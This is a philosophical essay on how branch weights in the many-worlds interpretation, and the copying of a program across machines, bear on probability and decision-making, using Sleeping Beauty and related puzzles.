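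Baxter is right that collapse theories also postulate their probabilities. It is less clear what Alice is uncertain of in the many-worlds interpretation. If there is a collapse, she will have one future record and doesn't know which. In the many-worlds interpretation, she can list all the future records and say which successor will have each one. Baxter replies that she doesn't yet have any of these records, and that her uncertainty is about several future observers rather than one. Someone who thinks uncertainty requires an unknown fact will not accept this reply.

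A postulate about probability does avoid a gap in Deutsch and Wallace's approach. Baxter cites Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault, who argued in 2014 that the approach is not empirically viable. Even if a rational agent must bet by branch weights, it doesn't follow that the weights are the chances of laboratory results. Anyone who equates the two also has to explain why the weights match measurement statistics. Kent makes much the same point with his example of intensified feelings.

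### A postulate for copies

We could make the same kind of postulate for a program. At noon it is certain that one successor will see blue and another green, and each will see only one colour. We can define a variable whose value for each of the two copies is the colour it sees, and then assign probabilities to blue and green without using amplitudes.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. Alice's quantum state determines her branch weights whether or not anyone interprets them as probabilities. The same amplitudes also determine interference, so they have a physical role apart from weighting branches. For the two machines, we could give every copy the same weight, weight each copy in proportion to its circuitry, or divide a copy's weight equally among its successors whenever the operator copies it. Each rule gives probabilities that add up to 1, and nothing in the physics of the machines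 determines which rule is correct.

Experience wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose the operator copies every running program in each of ten rounds. One copy sees blue and the other sees green, and the machine showing blue always has twice as much circuitry. After ten rounds there are 1,024 records. Weighting by circuitry gives blue a probability of 2/3 in each round, and counting copies gives it 1/2. A copy that has seen blue seven times has evidence for the circuitry rule by a factor of about 2.2, while one that has seen it five times has evidence for counting by a factor of about 1.8. Both copies exist whichever rule is correct, and an operator who inspected all the machines would find the same thing either way.

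Alice's theory also implies that some observers will have misleading records, but it specifies her weights in advance. For a program, we would have to choose the weights on other grounds. Sebens and Carroll's exchange argument is one reason to treat machines of the same make equally, so if the program is copied once onto two such machines, each has a probability of 1/2. If the operator later duplicates the copy in the blue room, we would also have to postulate whether the copy in the green room keeps its 1/2 or drops to 1/3.

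## Whether the argument against counting holds when copying is repeated

If an operator copies a program once, onto a machine of the same make, the counting, ancestry and hardware rules all give each of its two successors a weight of 1/2. The rules no longer all agree when the operator copies one of those successors again.

### Copying the winner

Suppose the operator pays £60 to one of the two successors and nothing to the other. He then copies the paid successor, along with its £60, onto a third machine. Nothing else changes, and the paid successor doesn't mind being copied. The second copying corresponds to the idle measurement in Wallace's argument against counting branches.

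Under the counting rule, the extra copying raises the value of the program's prospect at noon from £30 to £40, because two of its three successors now hold £60. For a reward of utility r, the value rises from r/2 to 2r/3, just as it does for Alice. Under the ancestry rule, each copying divides an agent's weight equally among its successors. The winner's two successors therefore get 1/4 each, and the prospect is still worth £30. The hardware rule gives £40 if the operator adds a third machine. But if he makes the extra copy by splitting the winner's machine into two thinner ones, half of the circuitry still runs winners, and the value stays at £30.

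The operator could instead copy the loser and pay £60 to one of the two results. This also leaves three successors, two of them with £60. The rules give these values at noon:

| Rule | Winner copied onto a new machine | Winner's machine split | Loser copied onto a new machine, one result paid | Loser's machine split, one result paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | £40 | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Ancestry | £30 | £30 | £45 | £45 |
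| Hardware | £40 | £30 | £40 | £45 |

### Two plans with the same result

The ancestry rule gives different values to two plans that can end in the same way. Suppose the program starts on machine 1, and the operator copies it onto machine 2 and pays machine 1 £60. Under the plan "copy the winner", he next copies machine 1, with its money, onto machine 3. Under "copy the loser", he copies machine 2 onto machine 3 and then pays machine 3 £60. Either way, machines 1 and 3 have £60 each and machine 2 has nothing. If he also wipes his log and every trace in the machines' memories of which was copied from which, both plans leave the same physical state, apart from microscopic details.

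We now apply four principles to the program. Equal treatment means that two successors on equal machines count equally. Copying indifference means that an agent doesn't mind being copied if all its successors get the same reward. The other two, diachronic consistency and state supervenience, are Wallace's axioms.

By equal treatment and copying indifference, £60 for one of two successors is worth £30. In "copy the winner", the winner values its future at £60, since it doesn't mind being copied, and the loser values its future at nothing. In "copy the loser", the winner again has £60, but the loser will have two successors, one of them with £60, so the loser's future is worth £30 to it. By diachronic consistency, the program can use its successors' own valuations:

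Copy the winner: (£60 + £0)/2 = £30

Copy the loser: (£60 + £30)/2 = £45

In general, the values are r/2 and 3r/4. But the plans produce the same final state, so state supervenience requires them to have the same value. Therefore, the four principles can't all be true.

Weighting the copies unequally doesn't help much. Suppose that at each copying the program gives 2/3 of the weight to the successor on the old machine and 1/3 to the one on the new machine. "Copy the winner" is then worth £40 and "copy the loser" about £46.67. The two plans are worth the same only if new copies get no weight. If new copies get any weight, the loser prefers the plan that pays one of its successors and the winner is indifferent, so the program must prefer that plan too.

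No published version of this three-machine case seems to exist, but two examples come close. In Wallace's simplest branching tree, a bet on heads was worth 1/2 or 2/3, depending on whether the universe split in two steps or all at once. The three-machine case uses only two-way copying, so it avoids the possible objection that a three-way split needs its own rule. In Kent's example, from an appendix to *One world versus many*, an agent runs an experiment with three outcomes, then runs a two-outcome experiment only if he sees outcome 1. He has three successors after the first experiment and four after the second, and he values them equally at each stage. Two of the four inherit whatever he left to the successor who saw outcome 1, so that successor's line deserves a third of his concern by the first count and half by the second. Which bet he should make therefore depends on which count he uses.

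The conflict doesn't arise for branches. Let Alice measure a particle with equal amplitudes and win a prize on "up". In the counterpart of "copy the winner", her "up" successor makes an idle measurement with two equal-amplitude results. In the counterpart of "copy the loser", her "down" successor makes the measurement and gets a prize on one of the results. After everyone has erased the records, the states are

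Winner measures: √(1/4) |X⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/4) |Y⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/2) |Z⟩|no prize⟩

Loser measures: √(1/2) |X⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/4) |Y⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/4) |Z⟩|no prize⟩

Both states have three branches, two with a prize, but those two branches have a total weight of 1/2 in one state and 3/4 in the other. Erasure can't remove this difference, because the Schrödinger equation conserves the weights. The final states therefore differ, and state supervenience doesn't require Alice to value them equally.

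A fixed stock of machines avoids the conflict in the same way. If four identical machines are running from the start, the counterpart of "copy the winner" leaves two with money and the counterpart of "copy the loser" leaves three. The conflict arises when the operator makes new machines, so it does not affect the earlier argument about twelve machines.

### Weighting by ancestry

A program that follows the ancestry rule keeps copying indifference and gives up state supervenience. Wallace gives a reason to do this in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, an earlier version of his proof, although he meant the argument to apply to branches. The argument assumes that someone about to split should expect to become one successor or the other. Suppose a bettor will see heads or tails, and a hidden device multiplies her successors on heads by showing each of them a different number from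 one to a million. She is uncertain whether she will see heads and, if she does, which number she will see. Since she doesn't care about the number, it makes no difference to a bet on heads.

A program that reasons this way at noon expects to become the winner or the loser with equal probability. If the operator copies the winner, the program is also uncertain which winner it will become, but both have £60. Each winner then has weight 1/4 and the loser has weight 1/2, as the ancestry rule requires.

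Kent proposes the same rule for the agent with two experiments. The two successors who remember both experiments get 1/6 each, and the two who remember only one get 1/3 each. He thinks this is consistent and not obviously more absurd than weighting branches by squared amplitude. But his version relies on what successors remember, which causes a problem if someone can wipe their memories. Before the wipe, "copy the winner" is worth £30 to a program that weights successors by remembered ancestry. After the wipe, the three successors have the same memories, so if they then count equally, "copy the winner" is worth £40. The program would pay up to £10 for a wipe that none of its successors cares about. To avoid this, the rule has to use the successors' actual ancestry, even if nobody can find out what it was.

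Wallace defends state supervenience mainly by arguing that there is no fine-grained fact about how branches formed. This defence fails for machines, because the operator knows the order in which he copied them. But another still applies. Wallace asks why an agent should care what happened during a quick series of games if the rewards can be spent only afterwards. He doesn't rest much on this appeal to intuition, but it fits the program's case well, because the copying takes a moment, the successors spend their money afterwards, and none of them has any interest in its own ancestry.

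The rule also makes the weights depend on trivial details of the copying. Suppose the operator wants the program on eleven machines and copies it along a chain, from machine 1 to machine 2, from machine 2 to machine 3, and so on. Machine 1 ends up with weight 1/2, while the last two machines get 1/1,024 each. If he instead sends the program from machine 1 to all ten new machines at once, each of the eleven gets 1/11. Whether the program should prefer to have its money on machine 1 rather than machine 11 therefore depends on how a technician set up the network.

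The ancestry rule may also conflict with what the successors believe. Suppose the operator has copied the winner, a bank holds the accounts elsewhere, and none of the three copies has looked at its balance. Sebens and Carroll's exchange argument implies that each copy should give a credence of 2/3 to having £60. If each copy is then offered a ticket that costs £35 and pays £60 if the holder is a winner, it expects to gain £5 by buying. But at noon the program gives winners a total weight of only 1/2 and expects the same purchase to lose £5, so it would want to forbid its successors to buy. The program and its successors could avoid this disagreement only if the copies also set their credences by ancestry. Identical copies on identical machines would then have to give unequal credences to being on each machine.

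### Disagreeing with one's successors

A program that applies the counting rule to its own future, and expects its successors to do the same, violates diachronic consistency. At noon the program would pay up to £10 to have the operator copy the winner, but the winner is indifferent to being copied. This conflict is minor, since the winner won't resist. But suppose that copying costs money, and each of the two resulting winners has £50 instead of £60. The winner would now refuse. The program at noon would still want the operator to copy the winner, even by force, because two thirds of £50 is about £33, which is more than the £30 it expects without copying. The same is true for any cost below £15 per winner.

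Wallace concedes that forcing a copy of oneself to do a dangerous job may be callous but isn't irrational. That concession covers exactly the kind of coercion at issue here. He objects to treating successors on branches the same way because branching never stops.

Kent uses this concession against him. For the sake of variety, Kent would like the world to contain one future self who is a king and another who is a beggar, though he knows the beggar would try to become a king if he could. He argues that if it isn't irrational to make a copy do an unpleasant job, it isn't irrational to make one a beggar, even though the two will never meet. He adds that ordinary people violate diachronic consistency all the time, because their values change in ways they can't predict, and they still manage to act.

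Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, also doubts that constant branching makes the difference. Alice may branch trillions of times a second, but she makes decisions far less often, so an occasional decision that her successors will regret needn't stop her from acting. He compares her to a grandparent who wants all the grandchildren to do equally well, while each parent cares only about their own children. He also argues that an agent who follows the Born rule has a concern that none of her successors shares, because nobody cares about the weight of her own branch.

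That last argument is unfair to Wallace. Alice's successors never have to choose between her wishes and their own, because they can't change their weights, whereas a winner can refuse to be copied. But Finkelstein's point about decisions applies well to machines. If the operator copies the program twice in its life, the program faces at most a couple of these conflicts, and it can plan for them as people plan ahead to avoid drinking too much.

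Violating diachronic consistency is more dangerous when copying is frequent, as one of Kent's examples illustrates. An agent judges each prospect by how well the successor at a fixed rank does, such as the one who does better than only 5 per cent of the others, measured by branch weight. Someone offers to pay her to stand in a radiation field that kills her on branches with 1 in 10,000 of the weight each second. If she decides one second at a time, she keeps accepting, because the successor at that rank survives and gets paid. After an hour she is dead on branches with about 30 per cent of the weight. She would have refused a single offer for the whole hour, because the successor at that rank would be dead. Kent considers such a strategy defensible when decisions are separate and infrequent. By the same reasoning, a program copied every minute has a much better reason to obey diachronic consistency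 than one copied twice.

### When the operator keeps a log

The program could also give up copying indifference. Wallace admits in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* that the corresponding axiom for branches is "not at all obvious", and asks why he shouldn't care whether there will be one of him or a thousand in ten minutes. Besides the argument about uncertainty, he gives his usual reasons, that nobody could keep track of all the branching or predict how much more is to come, and that branches have no definite number.

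The practical reasons assume that a rational strategy must be one somebody could follow, at least approximately. Wallace defends this by imagining a man who claims to want to date someone with a prime number of atoms in her body. Since the man can do nothing to bring this about, he will choose his dates by other criteria, and Wallace suggests that those criteria are his real desires. Mallah objects that the practical difficulty of a strategy is irrelevant to whether branching affects probabilities. He adds that an agent may sometimes be able to influence branching, for instance by producing entropy faster.

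Unlike the man who wants a prime number of atoms, a program that wants more successors can read the operator's log, ask him for another copy and compare the benefit with the price of a machine. It also doesn't need to monitor microscopic events. The lack of a definite number is less of a problem too, since machines of the same make can usually be counted. When the number is vague, one could average it over a range of reasonable ways to count, as *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) suggests for branches.

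Some of the worry about the distant future remains. If the operator doubles the winner's line every day for ten days and never copies the loser, 1,024 of the program's 1,025 successors will hold £60. By the counting rule, the prospect at noon is then worth about £59.94 instead of £30. The program would have to predict ten days of copying before it could value a simple bet. This is feasible if copying is rare and each copy needs an expensive machine, but hopeless if anyone can copy the program at any time for almost nothing.

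The result depends on whether the program averages its successors' rewards or adds them up. The counting rule averages them, so a winner who applies it to its own successors gets £60 whether there are one or two of them, and therefore disagrees with the program. If both add up their successors' rewards instead, the winner values being copied at £120, and the program agrees. "Copy the winner" and "copy the loser" are both worth £120. The total rule treats equal machines equally and satisfies diachronic consistency and state supervenience, so it has to give up only copying indifference.

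Kent similarly suggests that the agent with two experiments could add up the welfare in every stretch of every successor's life, including the stretch between the experiments. He compares this to the problem of leaving money to a family. A parent can reasonably value their children equally and their unborn grandchildren equally, but if one child has two children and another has none, the parent has to decide how to combine these aims in the will.

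Wallace's theorem fixes utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point, which is enough to compare averages but not to apply the total rule. Suppose the program can have one successor with utility 10 or two with utility 4 each. Under the total rule, the single successor is better, by 10 to 8. If we add 5 to every utility, which changes nothing in Wallace's theory, the two successors are better, by 18 to 15. A program that uses totals must therefore know how good a copy's life has to be before adding that copy is an improvement. The total rule also doesn't give the program probabilities, because the successors' weights no longer add up to 1.

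### Whether more copies mean more value

If additional copies with good lives add value, perhaps additional branches do too. *Ethics in Many Worlds* explores this idea with a simplified model in which every world becomes ten worlds each day. Someone can have a five-hour visit to a spa today or a two-hour visit in ten days. Ten billion successors would enjoy the later visit, for a total of twenty billion hours, so anyone who wants to maximize total welfare should wait. For the same reason, they should prefer a day at the dentist now to half an hour in ten days. The essay considers only what is morally best and suggests that what is in the person's own interest is a harder question.

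One reply is that branching dilutes value, so if a mind splits into ten, each matters a tenth as much and the total stays the same. The essay calls this odd, because an experience feels the same however small its measure, and because a person's welfare would matter far less today than it did yesterday. But the dilution doesn't affect today's choices, because it applies equally to every option. In comparisons between days, the larger number of successors makes up for the dilution. A commenter on the essay answers the point about feelings much as Bostrom does for fractions of a mind. The commenter treats measure as a generalized headcount, which affects how much pain there is but not how the pain feels.

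This reply is plausible for branches because their total weight stays the same, and it doesn't require a number of branches. Machines have no such conserved quantity. An operator who makes ten billion copies over ten days has to buy ten billion machines and pay for their electricity, and there seems to be no reason why each copy's enjoyment should count for less because he bought the others. Postponing a treat until the copies exist is then no stranger than postponing a party until the guests have arrived. A program may still divide its concern among its successors, as the ancestry rule recommends, but that would be a policy for planning its own future and wouldn't make a copy's pain any less bad.

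Another reply is that all the later minds were there from the start, overlapping until something separated them. The essay objects, using a case much like the sawn dominoes, that a conscious machine would then already have to contain every mind that anyone could later split off by dividing its wires, which the essay calls nonsense. Jacob Ross argues that similar cases, in which a person divides, force us to give up basic intuitions of everyday ethics. Noonan (2023) rejects this conclusion in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*. Applied to the program, the idea of overlapping minds awkwardly implies that the machine contains three minds at noon if the operator will later copy the winner and two if he won't, so the number depends on a decision he hasn't yet made.

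Some aims call for neither averaging nor adding up outcomes across successors. In *Duplication versus probability*, a messenger with an urgent message for a general falls into a deep hole. He can pull a lever that creates a duplicate of him outside, or take the lever apart and use its wiring as a rope, with a 50 per cent chance of climbing out. If he cares only about the message, he should pull the lever, because the duplicate is certain to deliver it. Giving each successor a weight of 1/2 and averaging would make the two options equally good. Adding up deliveries would make two duplicates outside twice as good as one, although the general needs the message only once.

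The messenger and his duplicate also want the same thing, so it doesn't matter to them which one succeeds. If the program's only aim were to deliver a message, and £60 were enough to pay for that, "copy the winner" and "copy the loser" would be equally good. The loser would have no reason to want £60 for one of its successors, because the winner could already pay. The four principles conflict only when each successor cares about the money in its own account.

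## Copies made inside a branch

In the examples so far, either quantum branching divided an agent or an operator copied it. Both can happen at once, and the agent then needs a rule that combines branch weight with the number of copies.

Suppose the operator measures Alice's particle, which has weight 1/3 for "down" and 2/3 for "up". He runs the program on four machines of the same make if the result is "down", and on one if it is "up". Until they learn the result, the five copies are in the same computational state, and each must decide how confident to be in "down".

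### One measurement and five copies

By weight alone, the answer is 1/3. The four "down" copies share the weight of their branch, so each has 1/12. By weight times number, the answer is 2/3. Each copy has the whole weight of its branch, so the four "down" copies have 4/3 together and the "up" copy has 2/3, for a total of 2. By number alone, the answer is 4/5, because four of the five copies are on the "down" branch. This last rule requires us to pretend that each result produces exactly one branch.

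The rules also differ when the operator makes no extra copies but measures again on the "down" branch, with four equal-amplitude results. This leaves one copy on each of four branches of weight 1/12.

| Rule | One copy on each branch | Four copies on "down", one on "up" | Four-way measurement on "down", no extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight times number | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
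| Number alone | 1/2 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

Someone who accepts the Born rule but thinks that identical copies add nothing can use weight alone. So can a follower of the ancestry rule, who divides a branch's weight among the copies made there. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends using weight alone for repeated awakenings. If we give equal credence to all observers with the same evidence, whether they are on one branch or several, we use number alone. Mallah would count computations, so his answer depends on whether their number is proportional to squared amplitude. If it is, he gets 2/3, and if it isn't, he may get 4/5.

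Sebens and Carroll defend weight times number, as do Berry Groisman, Na'ama Hallakoun and Lev Vaidman. In *Re: Many worlds theory of immortality*, Finney (2005) states the idea behind it, that copying a mind within a universe doubles its measure but the splitting of worlds leaves it unchanged. Jesse Mazer asked him what the measure doubles relative to, since copying a whole planet would change nobody's share. In this case, it doubles relative to the program's successor on the other branch. Vaidman's *All is Psi* (2016) makes a similar distinction between planets and quantum worlds. Each planet has a "measure of existence" of 1, because it either exists or doesn't, but quantum worlds can have different measures. He postulates that we should bet on quantum results according to those measures.

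Khawaja's measure of inaccuracy makes the disagreement precise. If every copy gives "down" a credence of x, each "down" copy has an error of (1 − x)² and the "up" copy has an error of x². We can total these errors in three ways:

4(1 − x)² + x², which is smallest when x = 4/5

(4/3)(1 − x)² + (2/3)x², which is smallest when x = 2/3

(1/3)(1 − x)² + (2/3)x², which is smallest when x = 1/3

The top line adds the five errors without weighting them. The middle line multiplies each error by its branch weight before adding, and the bottom line averages the errors within each branch before applying the weights. Anyone who defends using weight alone therefore has to explain why three more mistaken copies don't increase the total error.

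Sebens and Carroll derive their rule from the stronger version of their separability principle. The four "down" copies are physically identical, so they get equal credence. Each should get half the credence of the "up" copy, because their branch weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. Each "down" copy therefore gets 1/6 and the "up" copy gets 1/3. To justify the ratio, Sebens and Carroll refer back to their derivation of the Born rule, but each branch in that derivation held a single Alice. Someone who prefers weight alone can object that the ratio changes when one branch holds more copies. To answer that objection, we need an argument from a puzzle about memory loss.

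### Sleeping Beauty with a quantum coin

Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The puzzle is how confident she should then be that the coin landed heads.

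"Halfers" answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty, who knew she would wake whatever happened, has learned nothing about it. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian* (2009), could find only one definite halfer in print, the philosopher David Lewis. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) still cites many more works for 1/3 than for 1/2.

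In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the two awakenings after tails are like two copies that run at different times. If a quantum measurement with equal branch weights replaces the coin, using weight alone gives heads a probability of 1/2. Multiplying weight by the number of awakenings gives 1/3, and so does using the number alone, because the weights are equal. We can therefore use the debate over this problem to decide whether repeated awakenings add to a branch's share, but we need unequal weights to distinguish between the two rules under which they do.

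*Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics* (2018) disputes the comparison, distinguishing Beauty from an observer who is actually replicated. Beauty's coin produces only two objectively distinct cases, whereas replication can produce three physical copies. On that view, one could be a halfer about Beauty and still count physical copies when an observer is replicated.

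Peter Lewis (not David Lewis) argued in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007) that an Everettian has to be a halfer. He starts with a version that has no coin, in which Beauty wakes on both days. Her experience branches much as Alice's does. Her Sunday self is continuous with each later self, but the later selves have no memories of each other, and neither knows which of the two she is. Everettians say that Alice should treat two equal branches as if only one would happen, with a chance of 1/2 each, and Lewis sees no good reason to treat Beauty's two awakenings differently. With the coin restored, tails in effect leads to a second toss that decides whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday. She expects one awakening however the first coin lands, so she has no reason to favour tails.

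He says that thirders must reject many worlds and Everettians must be halfers. If we apply his reasoning to the five copies, we replace the four copies on the "down" branch with a four-way measurement that leaves only one copy on each branch, which gives 1/3.

Papineau and Durà-Vilà reply that awakenings aren't branches, because a single branch contains both tails awakenings. Beauty should therefore be certain on Sunday that both will happen if the coin lands tails. Lewis answers that the awakenings and quantum branching are alike in everything the agent can know from her own position, and that differences in the underlying reality shouldn't matter. In *Reply to Lewis*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà point out that credences about quantum results normally do depend on that reality, because they should match the objective probabilities. For an Everettian, those probabilities come from branches that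 decoherence has separated, and decoherence doesn't separate Monday's awakening from Tuesday's.

This answer lets an Everettian be a thirder, but it doesn't show that she should be one. Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, also objects that the answer conflates the probability that someone wakes on Monday with the probability, for someone who has just woken, that it is Monday now. The certainty on Sunday concerns only the first probability.

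Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman argue that Lewis's mistake is in the weights. In their calculation, which Zhang reports, the quantum state on each day has two equal terms, one for heads and one for tails, so the four combinations of day and result have equal measure. Beauty is asleep in one of them, Tuesday after heads, so when she wakes she can rule it out and give the other three 1/3 each. In *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014), Vaidman calls this a simple and transparent way to reach 1/3. A second quantum coin would change the result, because it would split the tails branch in two and halve the measure of each awakening after tails. Sebens and Carroll likewise give 1/3 when Beauty wakes twice on one branch and 1/2 when a second measurement picks the day.

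Zhang objects that a squared amplitude is the probability of a world, not of an event inside it. Zhang argues that heads has probability 1/2 because there is one split into two worlds of equal weight, and that nothing justifies rescaling the probabilities after removing a case. Zhang is right about what the amplitudes measure, but Beauty also has to divide her credence between two awakenings in the same world. The amplitude doesn't determine whether those awakenings share the world's weight or each have all of it.

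Zhang also compares thirders to the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who thought that two tosses of a coin would produce at least one head with probability 2/3. He reasoned that the game ends if the first toss is heads, which leaves three cases, and he treated them as equally likely. The comparison works against number alone, which makes the same mistake with branches. It is less fair to weight times number. After a first toss of tails, the second toss can land only one way, so its two possible results must share a probability of 1/2, whereas Beauty's Monday and Tuesday awakenings both happen if the coin lands tails.

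One of Groisman's examples may explain why both answers are attractive. Somebody puts one green ball in a box each time a coin lands heads and two red balls each time it lands tails. The probability that a given toss adds a green ball is 1/2, but after many tosses the probability of drawing a green ball is 1/3. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is like the draw, and Zhang thinks it is like the toss.

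### Coloured cards and a delayed measurement

Bradley defends the halfer answer by asking what a copy learns when it sees something. Suppose that the four "down" copies each see a card of a different colour, one of them red, and the "up" copy sees one of the four colours at random. A copy that starts with a credence of 1/3 in "down" now sees red. If its evidence is only that some copy sees red, this was certain on "down" and had a probability of 1/4 on "up". Its credence in "down" should then rise to

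(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4) = 2/3

This seemingly easy derivation of weight times number fails if an observation is treated as a sample from a population, as Bradley does in *Confirmation in a Branching World* (2011). The copy has learned that it sees red itself, and a randomly chosen "down" copy had a probability of only 1/4 of seeing red. That probability is the same on both branches, so the credence stays at 1/3.

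Bradley wants to avoid a serious problem for Everettians. If the fact that somebody sees a result counted as evidence, every observation would favour many worlds over a theory with one random result, because in many worlds somebody sees each result. Even the ancients could have confirmed many worlds by looking at the weather. Wilson agrees with Bradley about evidence and concludes that seeing the card shouldn't change a copy's credence, but he thinks a thirder's credence should have shifted before anybody sees a card.

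His reason is Elga's argument from the timing of the toss, which we can adapt to unequal weights. Suppose the operator runs the program once on Monday and measures the particle that night. If the result is "down", he runs the program on three more days, wiping its memory each time. There are still four runs on the "down" branch and one on the "up" branch. A copy that learns it is Monday knows that the measurement is still to come, so by the Born rule its credence in "down" should be 1/3. Before learning this, it must therefore have given the Monday run on "up" twice the credence of the Monday run on "down". The four "down" runs get equal credence, so each has 1/6, and "down" has 2/3 in total.

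The other rules give strange advice on Monday. Under weight alone, a "down" run has 1/12 and the "up" run has 2/3, so a copy that learns it is Monday should lower its credence in "down" to 1/9. Under number alone, it should have a credence of 1/2. Both conflict with the weight of 1/3 for a measurement that hasn't happened yet. (Sebens and Carroll think there is nothing to be uncertain of before a measurement, so they would have to state this as a claim about betting odds.)

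Zhang, following Marc Burock, replies that a copy learns something extra when it hears that the measurement is still to come. If the operator measures on Sunday instead, a credence of 1/9 on Monday is correct. This reply is consistent, but as Wilson says of the original puzzle, the agent must then bet differently on a past toss and a future one, even though she knows that both are fair. The agent could instead keep a credence of 1/3 both before and after learning that it is Monday. Double halfers do this by giving up the standard rule for learning from evidence.

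The timing argument provides the ratio that Sebens and Carroll needed. It concerns runs on different days, so applying it to four machines running at once requires their further claim that it makes no difference when a copy exists.

Bradley, in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Wilson*, maintains that halfers are right and that thirders can't avoid the easy confirmation of many worlds. Wilson answers that a random process settles how Beauty's coin lands, but not which physical theory is true. Multiplying each branch's weight by the number of observers on it gives another possible answer. If we used this measure to compare theories, a world that split into two equally weighted branches, with one observer on each, would total 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same as a single world with one observer. Branching alone would therefore not favour many worlds, though a theory that put more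 copies on each branch would still gain.

### Copying after a lottery win

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes an apparent way to exploit the number of copies. A program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, which it wins on branches with a total weight of one in a billion. Before the draw, it arranges that if it wins, its computer will make a trillion copies of it and let them enjoy the news for ten seconds. The computer will then merge the copies by comparing their memories bit by bit and keeping one program. If the program loses, it wakes up as usual.

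If copies are counted by weight times number, the winning copies total 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000 during those ten seconds, compared with about 1 for the loser. A copy that doesn't yet know the result should therefore be 99.9 per cent confident that it has won. Counting by number alone also makes winning almost certain. Each winner expects to remain a winner after the merger, so the program seems able to send itself into a winning branch by renting some computers.

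Yudkowsky is unwilling to accept this, but he is uncomfortable with every alternative. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Multiplying weight by number gives the same result, since one merged winner again has a share of one in a billion. But if the program is almost certain to have won after five seconds, and winners stay winners, then by ordinary probability it is almost certain to have won after fifteen. The program could instead give up the idea that it has a future of its own to anticipate, but then it would have no reason to care more about its successors than about strangers.

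A weighting rule could also deny that identical copies add weight. The trick still works if distinct experiences count, because the computer could show each copy a slightly different scene and make them all forget the difference before merging. A rule that makes the copies share their branch's weight does block the trick. Each of the trillion winners then has a weight of 10⁻²¹, and their total is 10⁻⁹ both before and after merging.

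Quantum branching follows such a rule without anyone imposing it, because the Schrödinger equation conserves total weight. If the winner split its branch into a trillion equal parts and a large quantum computer merged them again, which is possible in principle, the merged branch would still have a weight of 10⁻⁹. Yudkowsky can't see how a similar law could apply to ordinary computers, where anyone can add or remove processors.

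Suppose the operator in the five-copy example starts with one copy on each branch, makes three more on "down", and later merges them. If credence is set by multiplying branch weight by the number of copies, the credence in "down" rises from 1/3 to 2/3 when the copies are made and returns to 1/3 when they are merged, although no copy learns the result. Using branch weight alone keeps it at 1/3 throughout.

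A bet helps show whether this shift is useful. Suppose that during the ten seconds no copy has seen the result, and each can pay 90p for a ticket that returns £1 if it has won. Since they are 99.9 per cent confident of having won, they all buy. After the merger, the winner has one account with an extra 10p, while the loser, whose branch has nearly all the weight, is 90p poorer. Before the draw, the program therefore has reason to forbid the purchase. If each winning copy could keep its own 10p, their total gains, multiplied by the weight of the winning branch, would come to £100, and the purchase would make sense for anyone who adds up successors' gains. The high credence is therefore a good guide only when each copy's result counts separately.

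That removes much of the mystery for someone who, like Sebens and Carroll, assigns credences only after the split. The computer gives a trillion winners ten seconds of pleasure each, on a branch of tiny weight, but it doesn't change the ticket's chance of winning. A person who plans by what they expect to experience still has a problem. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, asks whether someone who faces torture in an hour should make as many untortured copies as possible, to expect the torture less. The victim would suffer just as much. Dai suspects that anticipation is a product of evolution that will mislead us once people can copy minds. He prefers updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses by the consequences of its decisions, without using anticipation, but he admits that we would first have to restate many of our preferences.

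### Several observers in one quantum state

Page (2009) argues in *The Born Rule Dies* that the Born rule can't decide between these rules when the quantum state contains several copies of an observer, even though the rules all start from the same state. Physicists represent a yes-or-no question about a system by a projection operator, and the Born rule gives the probability of "yes". For the probabilities of different results to add up to 1, the results must exclude each other. "Up" and "down" exclude each other in a single laboratory, but in a universe with two identical laboratories, one copy of the observer can see "up" while the other sees "down".

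Suppose each laboratory measures its own particle with equal amplitudes. The probability that some copy sees "up" is 3/4, and so is the probability that some copy sees "down", for a total of 3/2. The probabilities for the left laboratory alone are 1/2 and 1/2, but a copy doesn't know whether it is on the left. Using Max Tegmark's terms, Page says that the Born rule works for a "bird" that sees the whole universe but not for the "frogs" inside it.

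No other projection operator solves the problem. Page requires that an observation which occurs nowhere in the state have probability zero, and that two observations have equal probability if the state contains equal numbers of them. With two laboratories, the operator for "up" must then give 1 when both see "up", 0 when both see "down", and 1/2 for every state in which they differ, including superpositions of the two ways of differing. But a projection operator that gives the required values when the laboratories agree must give 0 or 1 for some states in which they differ, so it cannot give 1/2 for all of them.

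In the case with five copies, all the copies on a branch see the same result, so the Born rule's probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 add up to 1. But suppose the operator shows blue to one of the "down" copies and green to the other three and the "up" copy. The probability that some copy sees blue is then 1/3, and the probability that some copy sees green is 1. To get credences that add up to 1, even a defender of weight alone must add a rule for dividing the "down" branch among its copies. Dividing its weight equally gives blue a credence of 1/12. Multiplying each branch's weight by its number of copies gives 1/6, and counting copies alone gives 1/5. Page concludes that the rule for observers is logically independent of the quantum state.

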